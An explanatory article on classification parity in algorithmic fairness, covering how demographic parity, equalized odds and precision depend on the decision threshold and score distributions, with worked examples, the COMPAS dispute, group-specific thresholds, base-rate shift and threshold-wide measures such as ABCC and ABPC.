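# Classification parity and the decision threshold: why equal group rates at one cut-off can vanish at another

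## Scores, thresholds and the group rates computed from them

Classification parity is a family of fairness criteria for systems that predict something about people, such as whether a borrower will default, whether a patient has diabetes or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Each criterion holds when a particular rate, computed from the system's yes-or-no decisions, is the same in every group, for example among men and among women. The rate may be the share of a group that gets a yes, or the share of harmless people the system flags as dangerous.

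Most of these systems produce a numerical score, and somebody then picks a cut-off that turns it into a yes or a no. Two groups can have equal rates at that cut-off even though their scores are distributed quite differently, and at another cut-off the rates may differ. The literature often conflates how often this happens with whether it counts against parity as a standard of fairness.

### From a score to a decision

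A developer starts with records of past cases, which include some features of each person (such as age, prior arrests or body mass index) and what later happened. Fitting a model to these records means finding a formula that predicts the outcome from the features. For a new person, the formula gives a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the person's risk. Risk here means the probability of the outcome given the features used, so it depends on which features are chosen. If a model uses only age and prior arrests, two people of the same age with the same number of prior arrests have the same risk, even if they differ in other ways.

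The decision threshold is a cut-off $t$. People with a score above $t$ get the positive decision and everybody else gets the negative one. The positive decision can be detention in a court or a blood test in a clinic, so "positive" does not mean good for the person. The choice of $t$ usually reflects how bad it is to flag someone needlessly compared with how bad it is to miss someone. At $t = 0.5$, people with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same decision, so the decisions don't show how far anyone's score was from the cut-off.

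That lost information is the score distribution, which is how one group's scores are spread between 0 and 1. When the scores equal the true risks, it is also the group's risk distribution. The average of a risk distribution equals the group's base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome. Two groups with different base rates therefore have different risk distributions, no matter which features the developer picks.

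Groups with the same base rate can also differ in how their risks are distributed. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and a model's scores equal their risks. The risks are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 in group 1 and from 0 to 1 in group 2. The average risk is 0.5 in both, so about 500 people in each group have the outcome. But everyone in group 1 has a risk within 0.2 of that average, while many people in group 2 have risks near 0 or 1.

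### Four cells and four rates

Put the threshold at 0.5. In each group 500 people score above it. In group 1 their risks run from 0.5 to 0.7 and average 0.6, so 300 of the 500 have the outcome and 200 do not. In group 2 the risks above the threshold run from 0.5 to 1 and average 0.75, which gives 375 and 125. The same arithmetic below the threshold completes a confusion matrix, the two-by-two table that crosses decisions with outcomes. Its four cells, and the rates that follow from them, are these:

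| At a threshold of 0.5 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): positive decision, has the outcome | 300 | 375 |
| False positives (FP): positive decision, no outcome | 200 | 125 |
| False negatives (FN): negative decision, has the outcome | 200 | 125 |
| True negatives (TN): negative decision, no outcome | 300 | 375 |
| Positive rate: (TP + FP) / everybody | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 40% | 25% |
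| True positive rate: TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 75% |
| Precision: TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 75% |

The false positive rate and precision are easy to mix up. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who get a positive decision, while precision is the share of people with a positive decision who have the outcome. Some writers report the false negative rate instead of the true positive rate; the two add up to 100%.

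Write $S$ for the score, $Y$ for the outcome (1 if the person has it, 0 if not) and $A$ for the group. Demographic parity holds at threshold $t$ when the positive rates are equal:

$$P(S > t \mid A = 1) = P(S > t \mid A = 2).$$

Equalized odds holds at $t$ when the false positive rates are equal and the true positive rates are equal as well:

$$P(S > t \mid Y = y, A = 1) = P(S > t \mid Y = y, A = 2) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

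Calibration is a property of the scores themselves. Among people of either group with score $s$, a share $s$ has the outcome:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = a) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and both groups } a.$$

In the table, demographic parity holds, with a selection rate of 50% in each group. Equalized odds fails because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate differ between the groups. Calibration holds because the scores equal the risks by construction, but precision still differs, at 60% against 75%. Chouldechova (2017) explains why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Equal precision at a threshold, or predictive parity, closely resembles calibration, but precision averages over everyone above the cut-off and so depends on where in that range each group's scores lie.

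Chouldechova defines each parity criterion "at a threshold" and writes the cut-off into the formula. Many papers instead write $\hat{Y}$ for the finished decision and state demographic parity as $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1)$. The content is the same, but this notation omits the threshold, so readers can easily mistake a fact about one cut-off for a fact about the model.

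### The COMPAS dispute

These measures became prominent through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, tested the tool in 2016 and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It obtained the scores of people booked in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend, which amounts to a threshold between 4 and 5.

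Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 scored above the cut-off, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe answered that one should look at precision. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend, which is close to equal. The individual scores had much the same meaning for both groups too. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, went through about 5,000 of the cases and found that among people with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended.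 (COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so the most one can ask of them is this weaker kind of calibration, in which a given score goes with the same reoffending rate in each group.)

Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova showed why with an identity that ties the rates together. Let $p$ be a group's base rate and PPV its precision. For every true positive there are $(1 - \text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives, and the true positives are the true positive rate (TPR) times the number of people with the outcome. Dividing by the number of people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

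$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

If precision is equal across groups and $p$ is not, the false positive and true positive rates cannot both be equal unless the predictor makes no false positives. In the Broward data, $p$ is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the factor $p/(1-p)$ is about 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. Even with identical precision and true positive rates, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

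Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 16% and 5%. The gap between the groups shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio grew from about two to about three. Chouldechova checked the whole range of cut-offs and found unequal error rates throughout. She found that precision, Northpointe's preferred measure, was approximately equal only where a positive decision required a score above 4 or some higher number. If the cut-off is so low that everyone counts as positive, each group's precision equals its base rate, which was 51% for one group and 39% for the other.

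*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how the two-year Broward data set was put together, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Precision in the original tables is therefore too high, but the false positive and false negative rates are barely affected. The data set also measures reoffending by arrests. If the police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned in 2016, black defendants may have more arrests for the same conduct, and the difference in measured base rates would then overstate the difference in behaviour.

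### Where the argument comes from

In the 2016 article, Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and two co-writers defended Northpointe's notion of fairness without dismissing ProPublica's finding. They suggested looking for policies that would make false positives less harmful, such as electronic monitoring in place of money bail. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel gave classification parity its name and argued that it fails as a standard whenever risk distributions differ. If the same risk threshold applies to everyone, groups with different risk distributions will generally have different positive rates, false positive rates and precision. A gap in one of these rates may mean that the decision-maker held one group to a harsher threshold, or only that the groups' risks are distributed differently. The rates alone don't show which, because they average over people far from the threshold (the margin),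 a problem economists already called infra-marginality.

The 2018 argument concerned decisions at a given threshold. In *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, Chen and Wu (2020) made the explicit claim about moving it. They credit Corbett-Davies and Goel with the term "classification parity" and with the view that it is a problematic measure. Chen and Wu drew two imaginary score distributions with different shapes but the same area to the right of a cut-off. Parity holds at that cut-off, but it "can be easily destroyed by changing the decision threshold". To remedy this, they trained models to produce score distributions that match across groups, so that parity holds at any cut-off.

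Chen and Wu borrow an argument from Corbett-Davies and Goel but define risk differently. For Corbett-Davies and Goel, risk is the probability that a person has the outcome, and its distribution in a group is fixed once the outcome and the features are chosen. Chen and Wu define their "risk score" as the probability that the classifier will predict a positive. This is a property of the model, so a developer can change its distribution at will. Chen and Wu's remedy therefore makes little sense under the original definition.

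The third paper in this line, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), can confuse readers who follow up a citation, because it has the same title as the 2018 version but is largely a different work, with three more co-authors. The 2018 version argued mostly from pretrial detention, while the later one works mainly with diabetes screening and college admissions. It no longer treats calibration as a fairness criterion in its own right. It also adds a measure-theoretic theorem showing that, for almost every collection of group risk distributions, the best threshold policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought the case still worth making because such criteria had spread beyond research. For example, a 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk tools to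 have equal error rates across groups.

### Three separate claims

These texts between them support three claims, which readers tend to absorb as one.

Two groups can have equal rates at one threshold even when their score distributions differ. In the example above, half of each group scores above 0.5, though the two distributions are very different.

Parity at one threshold can break at another, and part of the reason is arithmetic. A group's positive rates at all possible thresholds completely determine its score distribution, so if two groups' distributions differ, their positive rates must differ at some threshold. At a cut-off of 0.7, for example, group 1 has nobody above it and group 2 still has 300 people. But this doesn't guarantee a gap near a threshold anyone would want to use, or that such a gap would be large. Chen and Wu's claim that parity breaks "easily" is therefore empirical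 and needs data.

That parity is the wrong goal is a claim about fairness, and neither piece of arithmetic implies it. A court that will never change its threshold has little reason to worry that parity would fail at another. Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection still applies to that court, because equalizing the rates would generally require it to hold equally risky people to different thresholds depending on their group. Chen and Wu accepted that parity is fragile but concluded that it should hold at every threshold, a condition that Corbett-Davies and Goel have even more reason to reject than parity at one.

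## How moving the threshold breaks parity

Few decision-makers can promise to keep the same threshold. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a college, which has to adjust its threshold because the numbers of places and applicants vary from year to year, and of doctors who use a different threshold for patients with a family history of a disease. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) points out that a bank may not know its threshold when it commissions a score, because the threshold will depend on how much risk the bank is willing to take later. Whether parity holds after such a change depends on how many people in each group have scores near the threshold.

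### Areas and densities

Write $f_a$ for the density of group $a$'s scores, which is the height of a smoothed histogram scaled so that its total area is 1. The positive rate at threshold $t$ is the area to the right of $t$:

$$P_a(t) = \int_t^1 f_a(s)\,ds.$$

Demographic parity at $t$ means that two such areas are equal. It puts no constraint on their shapes.

Now raise the threshold by a small amount $h$. Group $a$ loses the people whose scores lie between $t$ and $t + h$, a share of about $h \cdot f_a(t)$. The threshold gap $D(t) = P_1(t) - P_2(t)$ therefore changes at the rate

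$$D'(t) = f_2(t) - f_1(t).$$

The group with more people at the cut-off loses more positive decisions when the cut-off rises and gains more when it falls. If parity holds at some threshold $t_0$, the gap at another threshold is the difference in densities added up along the way:

$$D(t) = \int_{t_0}^{t} \big(f_2(s) - f_1(s)\big)\,ds.$$

If the densities never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap at $t$ is at most $\varepsilon\,|t - t_0|$. Chen and Wu derived a similar bound, $\varepsilon$ times the smaller of $t$ and $1 - t$, which does not require parity at any threshold. Under both bounds, groups with similar densities can only have small gaps. Parity is easily lost when a large share of one group but only a small share of the other has scores close to the cut-off.

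Scores that come in steps, like the ten-point COMPAS scale, have no density, but the same thing happens in jumps. When the cut-off passes a score of 5, each group loses whatever share of its members scored exactly 5. Han and colleagues illustrate this with four people, two with scores of 0.35 and 0.55 in one group and two with 0.45 and 0.65 in the other. At a cut-off of 0.5, one person in each group passes. At 0.6 nobody in the first group passes and half of the second does, a gap of 0.5. (The paper prints 0.67, which must be a slip.)

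The gap in positive rates is zero at every threshold if and only if the two groups have the same score distribution. Identical distributions give equal positive rates at every threshold. Conversely, the share of a group that scores between two thresholds is the difference between its positive rates at those thresholds, so if the groups' positive rates are equal at every threshold, they have equal shares in every interval and therefore the same distribution. Chen and Wu showed only that equal distributions are sufficient. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, proved both directions and named the condition strong demographic parity.

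Equal average scores do not guarantee equal pass rates, although some training methods equalise only the averages because that is easier to impose. In another toy example from Han and colleagues, one group has four people with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and the other has six people with 0.5. Both groups average 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.45, one in five people in the first group and everyone in the second pass. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 leaves the first group's pass rate unchanged, but nobody in the second group passes.

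A group's average score equals the area under its positive rate curve, $\int_0^1 P_a(t)\,dt$. If two groups have the same average, the gaps between their curves must cancel over the whole range of thresholds. So if their score distributions differ, each group has the higher positive rate at some thresholds.

### The two-group example at other thresholds

The two-group example has this property, since risks average 0.5 in both groups. Group 1 has a density of 2.5 from 0.3 to 0.7 and zero elsewhere, and group 2 has a density of 1 throughout. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 removes about 25 of group 1's 1,000 members from the positive class, and about 10 members of group 2. At 0.6, the totals removed are 250 and 100, which leaves positive rates of 25% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. At 0.4, the rates are 75% and 60%.

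If the positive decision is a loan, the system appears to favour group 1 at a threshold of 0.4 and group 2 at 0.6, even though each person's score is the same in both cases.

The error rates follow from the same densities. At score $s$ a share $1 - s$ of people do not have the outcome, so the false positive rate weights each person above the threshold by $1 - s$. Working out the integrals gives, for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7,

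$$\text{FPR}_1(t) = 2.5\,(0.7 - t)(1.3 - t), \qquad \text{FPR}_2(t) = (1 - t)^2.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, these give 40% and 25%, as before. The false positive rates are equal when $(1 - t)^2 = 0.15$, at a threshold of about 0.613, where both are 15%. The positive rates at that threshold are about 22% and 39%. The true positive rates, $2.5\,(0.49 - t^2)$ and $1 - t^2$, are equal at a threshold of about 0.387.

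| Threshold | Positive rate, groups 1 and 2 | False positive rate, groups 1 and 2 | True positive rate, groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% and 70% | 100% and 49% | 100% and 91% |
| 0.387 | 78% and 61% | 71% and 38% | 85% and 85% |
| 0.4 | 75% and 60% | 67.5% and 36% | 82.5% and 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 40% and 25% | 60% and 75% |
| 0.6 | 25% and 40% | 17.5% and 16% | 32.5% and 64% |
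| 0.613 | 22% and 39% | 15% and 15% | 29% and 62% |
| 0.7 | 0% and 30% | 0% and 9% | 0% and 51% |

Each rate is equal across groups at a different threshold. No single threshold equalizes two of the rates, and so none satisfies equalized odds, unless it gives everyone or no one a positive decision.

As the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the true positive gap grows from 15 points to 51, while the false positive gap shrinks from 15 points to zero and then widens to only 9 points in the other direction. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports a similar divergence from an experiment in which raising the threshold brought the false positive gap close to zero and pushed the false negative gap towards one. Some of this divergence is unavoidable, because at a high enough cut-off hardly anyone without the outcome gets a positive decision in either group, so the false positive gap must be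 small. A small false positive gap at a strict threshold is therefore weak evidence that a system treats the groups alike.

### No parity at any threshold, or parity over a range

Demographic parity may hold only at thresholds that give everybody or nobody a positive decision. For example, one group's risks might be spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 and another's from 0.4 to 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the positive rates are 25% and 75%. The gap stays at 50 percentage points for any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, because both groups have a density of 2.5 in that range. The rates are equal only when the threshold is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If the two distributions don't overlap at all, a threshold between them gives a positive rate of zero in the lower-risk group and 100% in the other.

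If two groups have equal densities over an interval, the gap between their positive rates stays constant as the threshold moves within it, so a gap of zero stays zero. For example, a third group might have a density of 2 from 0.2 to 0.4, 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, and 2 from 0.6 to 0.8. Forty per cent of both this group and group 2 lies above 0.6, and their densities are equal between 0.4 and 0.6, so demographic parity holds at every threshold in that interval. Parity fails outside the interval. At 0.7, the positive rate is 20% for the third group and 30% for group 2.

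A decision-maker who will only use thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 does not need identical distributions. Vogel and colleagues give the example of a bank that will only consider thresholds at which few future defaulters get a loan, and they designed constraints that cover a chosen range of thresholds rather than all of them.

### Error rates depend on the distributions within each outcome class

The argument about areas also applies to error rates once each group is split by outcome. The false positive rate is an area under the score density of people without the outcome, and the true positive rate is an area under the density of those with it. Equalized odds holds at every threshold if and only if the groups' score distributions match within each outcome class. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, state this condition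 as independence between score and group among people with the same outcome.

Two groups can have the same score distribution in one outcome class but not in the other. In an illustration by Vogel and colleagues, loan applicants who will default have the same score distribution in both groups, so the false positive rates agree wherever the bank sets its cut-off. Among applicants who will repay, one group's scores are spread fairly evenly from 0.5 upward. The other group has a few low scorers, but most of its members score above 0.8. With a lenient cut-off, the bank rejects creditworthy applicants only from the second group, but with a strict one it rejects a larger share of those in the first.

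For calibrated scores the requirement is severe. Let $p_a$ be group $a$'s base rate. A share $s$ of the people with score $s$ have the outcome, so the score densities within the two classes are

$$\frac{s\,f_a(s)}{p_a} \quad \text{(with the outcome)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(1 - s)\,f_a(s)}{1 - p_a} \quad \text{(without it)}.$$

For the true and false positive rates to match across groups at every threshold, $f_1(s)/f_2(s)$ must equal both $p_1/p_2$ and $(1 - p_1)/(1 - p_2)$ at every score strictly between 0 and 1 that people receive. This requires equal base rates, which in turn make the entire score distributions equal. Calibrated scores for two groups with different base rates therefore cannot satisfy equalized odds at every threshold, unless the predictor is perfect and gives everyone a score of 0 or 1.

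### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues wanted to achieve equalized odds from scores that do not satisfy it, without retraining the model. They used the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that both rates are zero, and runs to the top right as the threshold falls and everyone gets a positive decision. Each group has its own curve, and equalized odds holds when both groups are at the same point on the plot.

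A common threshold usually puts groups at different points on their ROC curves, as 0.5 does in the two-group example. Separate thresholds let each group move along its own curve. This is enough to equalize the true positive rate alone, a weaker criterion that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. For example, lowering group 1's cut-off to 0.436 raises its true positive rate to 75%, the same as group 2's at 0.5. Separate thresholds can equalize both the true and false positive rates only where the curves meet, which here is only at the two corners. Between the corners, group 2's curve lies above group 1's because group 2's risks are more spread out and so better separate people with the outcome from people without it.

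Hardt and colleagues close the distance by randomizing. A group can reach any point between its curve and the diagonal if the decision-maker uses two thresholds, gives everyone above the upper one a positive decision and everyone below the lower one a negative decision, and decides at random for the people in between. Suppose group 1 keeps its threshold of 0.5. To match its false positive rate of 40% and true positive rate of 60%, group 2 needs thresholds of about 0.113 and 0.887, with a fair coin toss in between. The coin toss decides for about 775 of group 2's 1,000 members, so somebody with a risk of 15% has the same chance of a positive decision as somebody with a risk of 85%. This method achieves equalized odds by treating the more predictable group as if its members were as hard to predict as the others.

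All of these cut-offs belong to one operating point. Raising them all by 0.1 moves group 1 to a false positive rate of 17.5% and a true positive rate of 32.5%, and group 2, whose thresholds are now 0.213 and 0.987, to 31% and 49%. The equal opportunity cut-offs, now 0.536 and 0.6, also lose parity, with true positive rates of 51% and 64%. The same step moves the two groups different distances along their curves because different numbers of people have scores near each group's cut-offs. Restoring parity requires computing new thresholds from the curves.

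Parity can survive moving the thresholds in one exceptional case, which Hardt and colleagues discuss under the name "matching" ROC curves. Two groups' curves can follow the same line even though a given point on it corresponds to a different threshold in each group. In their construction, one group's scores are the other's plus a constant, within each outcome class. A common threshold then violates equalized odds, but thresholds that differ by that constant satisfy it, and still do if both move by the same amount. The same is true of demographic parity for the groups at 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8, where any two cut-offs 0.2 apart give equal positive rates. But this depends on the distributions differing by a pure shift, which there is no general reason to expect.

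Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A positive decision is a loan, and the outcome is not defaulting. They assumed that a loan is profitable when the chance of repayment is above 82%, which corresponds to a commonly used cut-off score of 620. A single cut-off for all groups earned the lender 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity thresholds earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Each policy sets thresholds for four racial groups based on the 82% figure. If the lender's costs change so that a loan is profitable only above, say, 90%, the lender has to set new thresholds.

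The list also depends on which rate one wants to equalize. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed this in 2018 with the Broward County records, taking a new arrest for a violent offence as the outcome and 25% as the best common threshold for detention. Equalizing false positive rates at the least cost requires thresholds of 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other, and equalizing detention rates requires 16% and 31%. (The paper gives the lower threshold to black defendants. Its discussion, in which white defendants face the stricter standard, fits only the reverse assignment.)

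### A fixed threshold and a changing population

Parity can also fail when the threshold stays fixed. *AdapFair* (2024) notes that a cut-off that gives parity in one dataset may not give it in another, or in the same population at a different time. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) works out exactly what happens when base rates change, possibly by different amounts in different groups. Its motivating case is a hospital that built a disease model on data from 2019 and still uses it in 2023, after the disease has become more common in one demographic group. The paper assumes that, within each group, people with the disease have the same mix of features as before, and so do people without it.

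Under this assumption, equalized odds still holds. The false positive rate depends only on the scores of people without the disease, and the true positive rate only on the scores of people with it. Neither distribution of scores has changed, so if the two rates were equal across groups in 2019, they are equal in 2023. The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity.

Demographic parity generally does not survive, because the positive rate mixes the two error rates in proportions that depend on the base rate:

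$$P_a = p_a\,\text{TPR}_a + (1 - p_a)\,\text{FPR}_a.$$

When the base rate changes from $p_a$ to $p_a'$, the positive rate changes by $(p_a' - p_a)(\text{TPR}_a - \text{FPR}_a)$. Parity before and after the change therefore requires

$$(p_1' - p_1)(\text{TPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_1) = (p_2' - p_2)(\text{TPR}_2 - \text{FPR}_2).$$

Asiaee and Aryan conclude that a fixed classifier can satisfy demographic parity under both sets of base rates only if the changes are in exactly this proportion or the classifier is uninformative, meaning that its true positive rate equals its false positive rate within each group. If only one group's base rate changes and the classifier is informative in that group, the classifier loses parity.

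Even identical changes in the groups' base rates can break parity. In the two-group example, if the threshold stays at 0.5 and both base rates rise from 50% to 60%, the positive rates rise from 50% to 52% in group 1 and 55% in group 2. They differ because the gap between the true and false positive rates is 20 points in group 1 and 50 in group 2. Parity would hold only if group 1's base rate rose two and a half times as much as group 2's. Asiaee and Aryan remark that parity holds if both base rates change in the same ratio. This example contradicts that remark but not their theorem, which states the right condition.

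Precision also changes in the example, rising from 60% to 69% in group 1 and from 75% to 82% in group 2. Asiaee and Aryan prove that equal precision, too, persists only in special cases. If precision was equal before the change, it stays equal only if the odds of the outcome, $p_a/(1 - p_a)$, have grown by the same factor in both groups.

Even when equalized odds survives a change in base rates, recalibrating the scores can break it. After a rise in the base rate from 50% to 60%, the odds of the outcome at any given score are 1.5 times what they were, so people with a score of 0.5 now have a risk of 0.6. If the hospital corrects the scores but keeps the cut-off at 0.5, the effect is the same as lowering the cut-off on the old scores to 0.4. Equalized odds may have held at 0.5 but not at 0.4, in which case the correction breaks it. If the groups' base rates have changed by different amounts,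 the correction is equivalent to moving the old cut-off by a different amount for each group.

In simulations by Asiaee and Aryan, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 however far they shifted the base rates, while the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to over 0.2. When they resampled a census dataset of people's gender and income, an unadjusted classifier had a demographic parity gap of 0.149 with base rates of 20% and 25%, and 0.216 with base rates of 8% and 45%. Choosing new thresholds for each group brought both gaps below 0.01, but in the simulated data the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from about 0.03 to about 0.15. The simulation and the resampling both enforce the assumption about features, so these results confirm the formulas but don't show how often real populations change in this way.

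Some changes clearly violate the assumption. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine prosecutors who start to pursue minor drug offences, mostly in one racial group, and so bring many more low-risk people before the court, which releases all of them. If 500 such people are added to group 1, each with a risk of 0.1, and the threshold stays at 0.5, there are still 200 false positives, but the number of people without the outcome rises from 500 to 950. Group 1's false positive rate drops from 40% to 21%, below group 2's 25%, although the court has not changed any of its decisions.

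## Measuring the gap over all thresholds

An audit that reports the gap at one threshold gives a single point on a curve. In the two-group example, the threshold gap $D(t)$ is zero at a threshold of 0, rises to 30 percentage points at 0.3, falls through zero at 0.5 to minus 30 points at 0.7, and returns to zero at 1. An auditor who checks only 0.5 would find no gap, even though the groups differ at every other threshold between 0 and 1. Several researchers have proposed numbers that summarize the whole curve.

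### Four summaries of the same two groups

Most studies of demographic parity report either the gap between the groups' mean scores or the threshold gap at a single cut-off, usually 0.5. Han and colleagues want to replace both measures, because either can be zero when the groups' score distributions differ. The two measures they propose are zero only when the distributions match, which is the condition that Chen and Wu train their models to meet.

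The first replacement is the area between the cumulative curves, or ABCC. A group's cumulative curve $F_a(t) = 1 - P_a(t)$ gives the share of the group that scores at or below $t$, so the vertical distance between two such curves is the threshold gap:

$$\text{ABCC} = \int_0^1 |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|\,dt = \int_0^1 |D(t)|\,dt.$$

Since thresholds run from 0 to 1, this area is also the average size of the gap across all thresholds, weighted equally. It is also a Wasserstein distance, the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

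The second replacement is the area between the densities, or ABPC:

$$\text{ABPC} = \int_0^1 |f_1(s) - f_2(s)|\,ds.$$

The L1 distance between the two groups' score distributions ranges from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they do not overlap. Half of this distance is the largest possible difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in the same set of scores.

| Measure | What it compares | Two-group example |
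|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean scores | Average scores | 0 |
| Gap at 0.5 | Positive rates at one cut-off | 0 |
| ABCC | Positive rates, averaged over all cut-offs | 0.15 |
| ABPC | Densities | 1.2 |

The ABCC is the total area of two triangles between the curve $D(t)$ and the axis, one on each side of 0.5. Each has a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.30, so each has an area of 0.075 and the ABCC is 0.15. For the ABPC, the densities differ by 1.5 between 0.3 and 0.7, which contributes 0.6, and by 1 elsewhere, which contributes another 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Half of that total, 0.6, is the difference between the shares of the two groups that score between 0.3 and 0.7, which are 100% of group 1 and 40% of group 2.

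The mean gap is zero because the triangles have opposite signs and cancel. ABCC ignores the signs, so it can never be smaller than the mean gap, and the two are equal only if the same group has the higher positive rate (or the groups tie) at every threshold. Reporting both is useful because an ABCC clearly larger than the mean gap shows that which group has the higher positive rate depends on the threshold.

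### Re-examining models trained to be fair

Han and colleagues applied the four measures to models trained for demographic parity with existing methods. They compared a plain four-layer neural network with two altered versions. The regularized version adds the gap in mean scores to the quantity that training minimizes. The adversarial version is trained against a second network that predicts a person's group from the score. Each result is an average over ten splits of the data into training and test sets.

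One of the datasets was Adult, a standard test case with records of 45,222 people from the 1994 US census, used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. With gender as the group, regularization cut the mean gap from 25.93% to 1.30% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. But the gap in positive rates fell only from 21.84% to 15.58%, and ABPC from 98.62% to 80.62% (on a scale up to 200%), so a developer who looked only at the mean gap would wrongly think the problem nearly solved.

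The adversarial version had a gap in positive rates of only 0.31%, but its ABPC averaged 87.92% and varied greatly between runs. Its accuracy was 76%, about what a model would get by predicting a low income for everybody, since about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. The gap was probably small because hardly anyone of either gender scored above the cut-off.

ACS-Employment is a much larger dataset, with 3.2 million records from the American Community Survey, and the task is to predict whether someone has a job. The results by gender were:

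| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Gap in positive rates | ABCC | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 81.78% | 6.73% | 5.49% | 7.12% | 42.18% |
| Regularized | 81.57% | 0.39% | 1.02% | 3.30% | 22.40% |
| Adversarial | 77.71% | 0.82% | 1.15% | 0.97% | 3.67% |

The regularized model is four points more accurate than the adversarial one. It is also at least as fair by the two older measures, but much less fair by ABCC and ABPC. If a user moved the cut-off away from 0.5, the gap between groups would on average be more than three times as large with the regularized model as with the adversarial one.

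In another census task, predicting income in the newer survey, the plain network had a mean gap of 7.47% and an ABCC of 7.47% for race, so one group had the higher positive rate at essentially every threshold. Regularization reduced the mean gap to 1.66% but the ABCC only to 2.48%, so part of the improvement in the mean came from gaps in opposite directions cancelling. For gender in the same data, both figures fell to 1.60%, with no sign of cancelling.

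The contrast was even starker on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of faces, where the task was to predict whether an annotator had labelled the face attractive. In one test, regularization cut the usual measure, the gap in positive rates, from 44% to 2%. ABPC rose from 47% to 66%, so by that measure the score distributions had moved further apart.

Han and colleagues conclude that the field has underestimated the conflict between fairness and accuracy, but their results support only the narrower claim that the choice of measure can decide which of two models looks fairer. The regularized model was penalized only for the mean gap, so its poor performance on the other measures is not surprising. They point out that a developer could train directly on ABCC or ABPC, but left that to later work.

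### Which thresholds count, and on what scale

ABCC gives a cut-off of 0.02 the same weight as one of 0.5. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, object that organisations with limited resources will never use most of the range. A phone company that offers discounts to customers who may leave can afford to make the offer only to those with high scores. Unequal distributions among the low scorers have no effect on who gets it. They therefore start the integral at the lowest cut-off $\tau$ that anyone would use:

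$$\text{ABCC}_\tau = \int_\tau^1 |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|\,dt.$$

In the two-group example, the average gap depends heavily on which thresholds a decision-maker uses. It is 15 points over all thresholds, 7.5 points between 0.4 and 0.6, and about 24 points between 0.6 and 0.8. These averages divide the area by the width of the range. $\text{ABCC}_\tau$ omits this division, so it can only fall as $\tau$ rises, whatever the groups look like.

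This complicates one of the results that De Vos and colleagues report. They trained models on the records of 7,032 telecom customers, after altering some of the outcomes for one sex to create bias, and found that models without a fairness penalty came out fairer when $\tau$ was higher. Part of that improvement comes from the shorter interval. Their main comparison avoids this problem because it holds $\tau$ fixed. With strong bias in the data, a penalty on only the highest scorers gave better combinations of fairness and predictive performance in the relevant range than a penalty on the entire distribution. With weak bias, the two penalties did about equally well.

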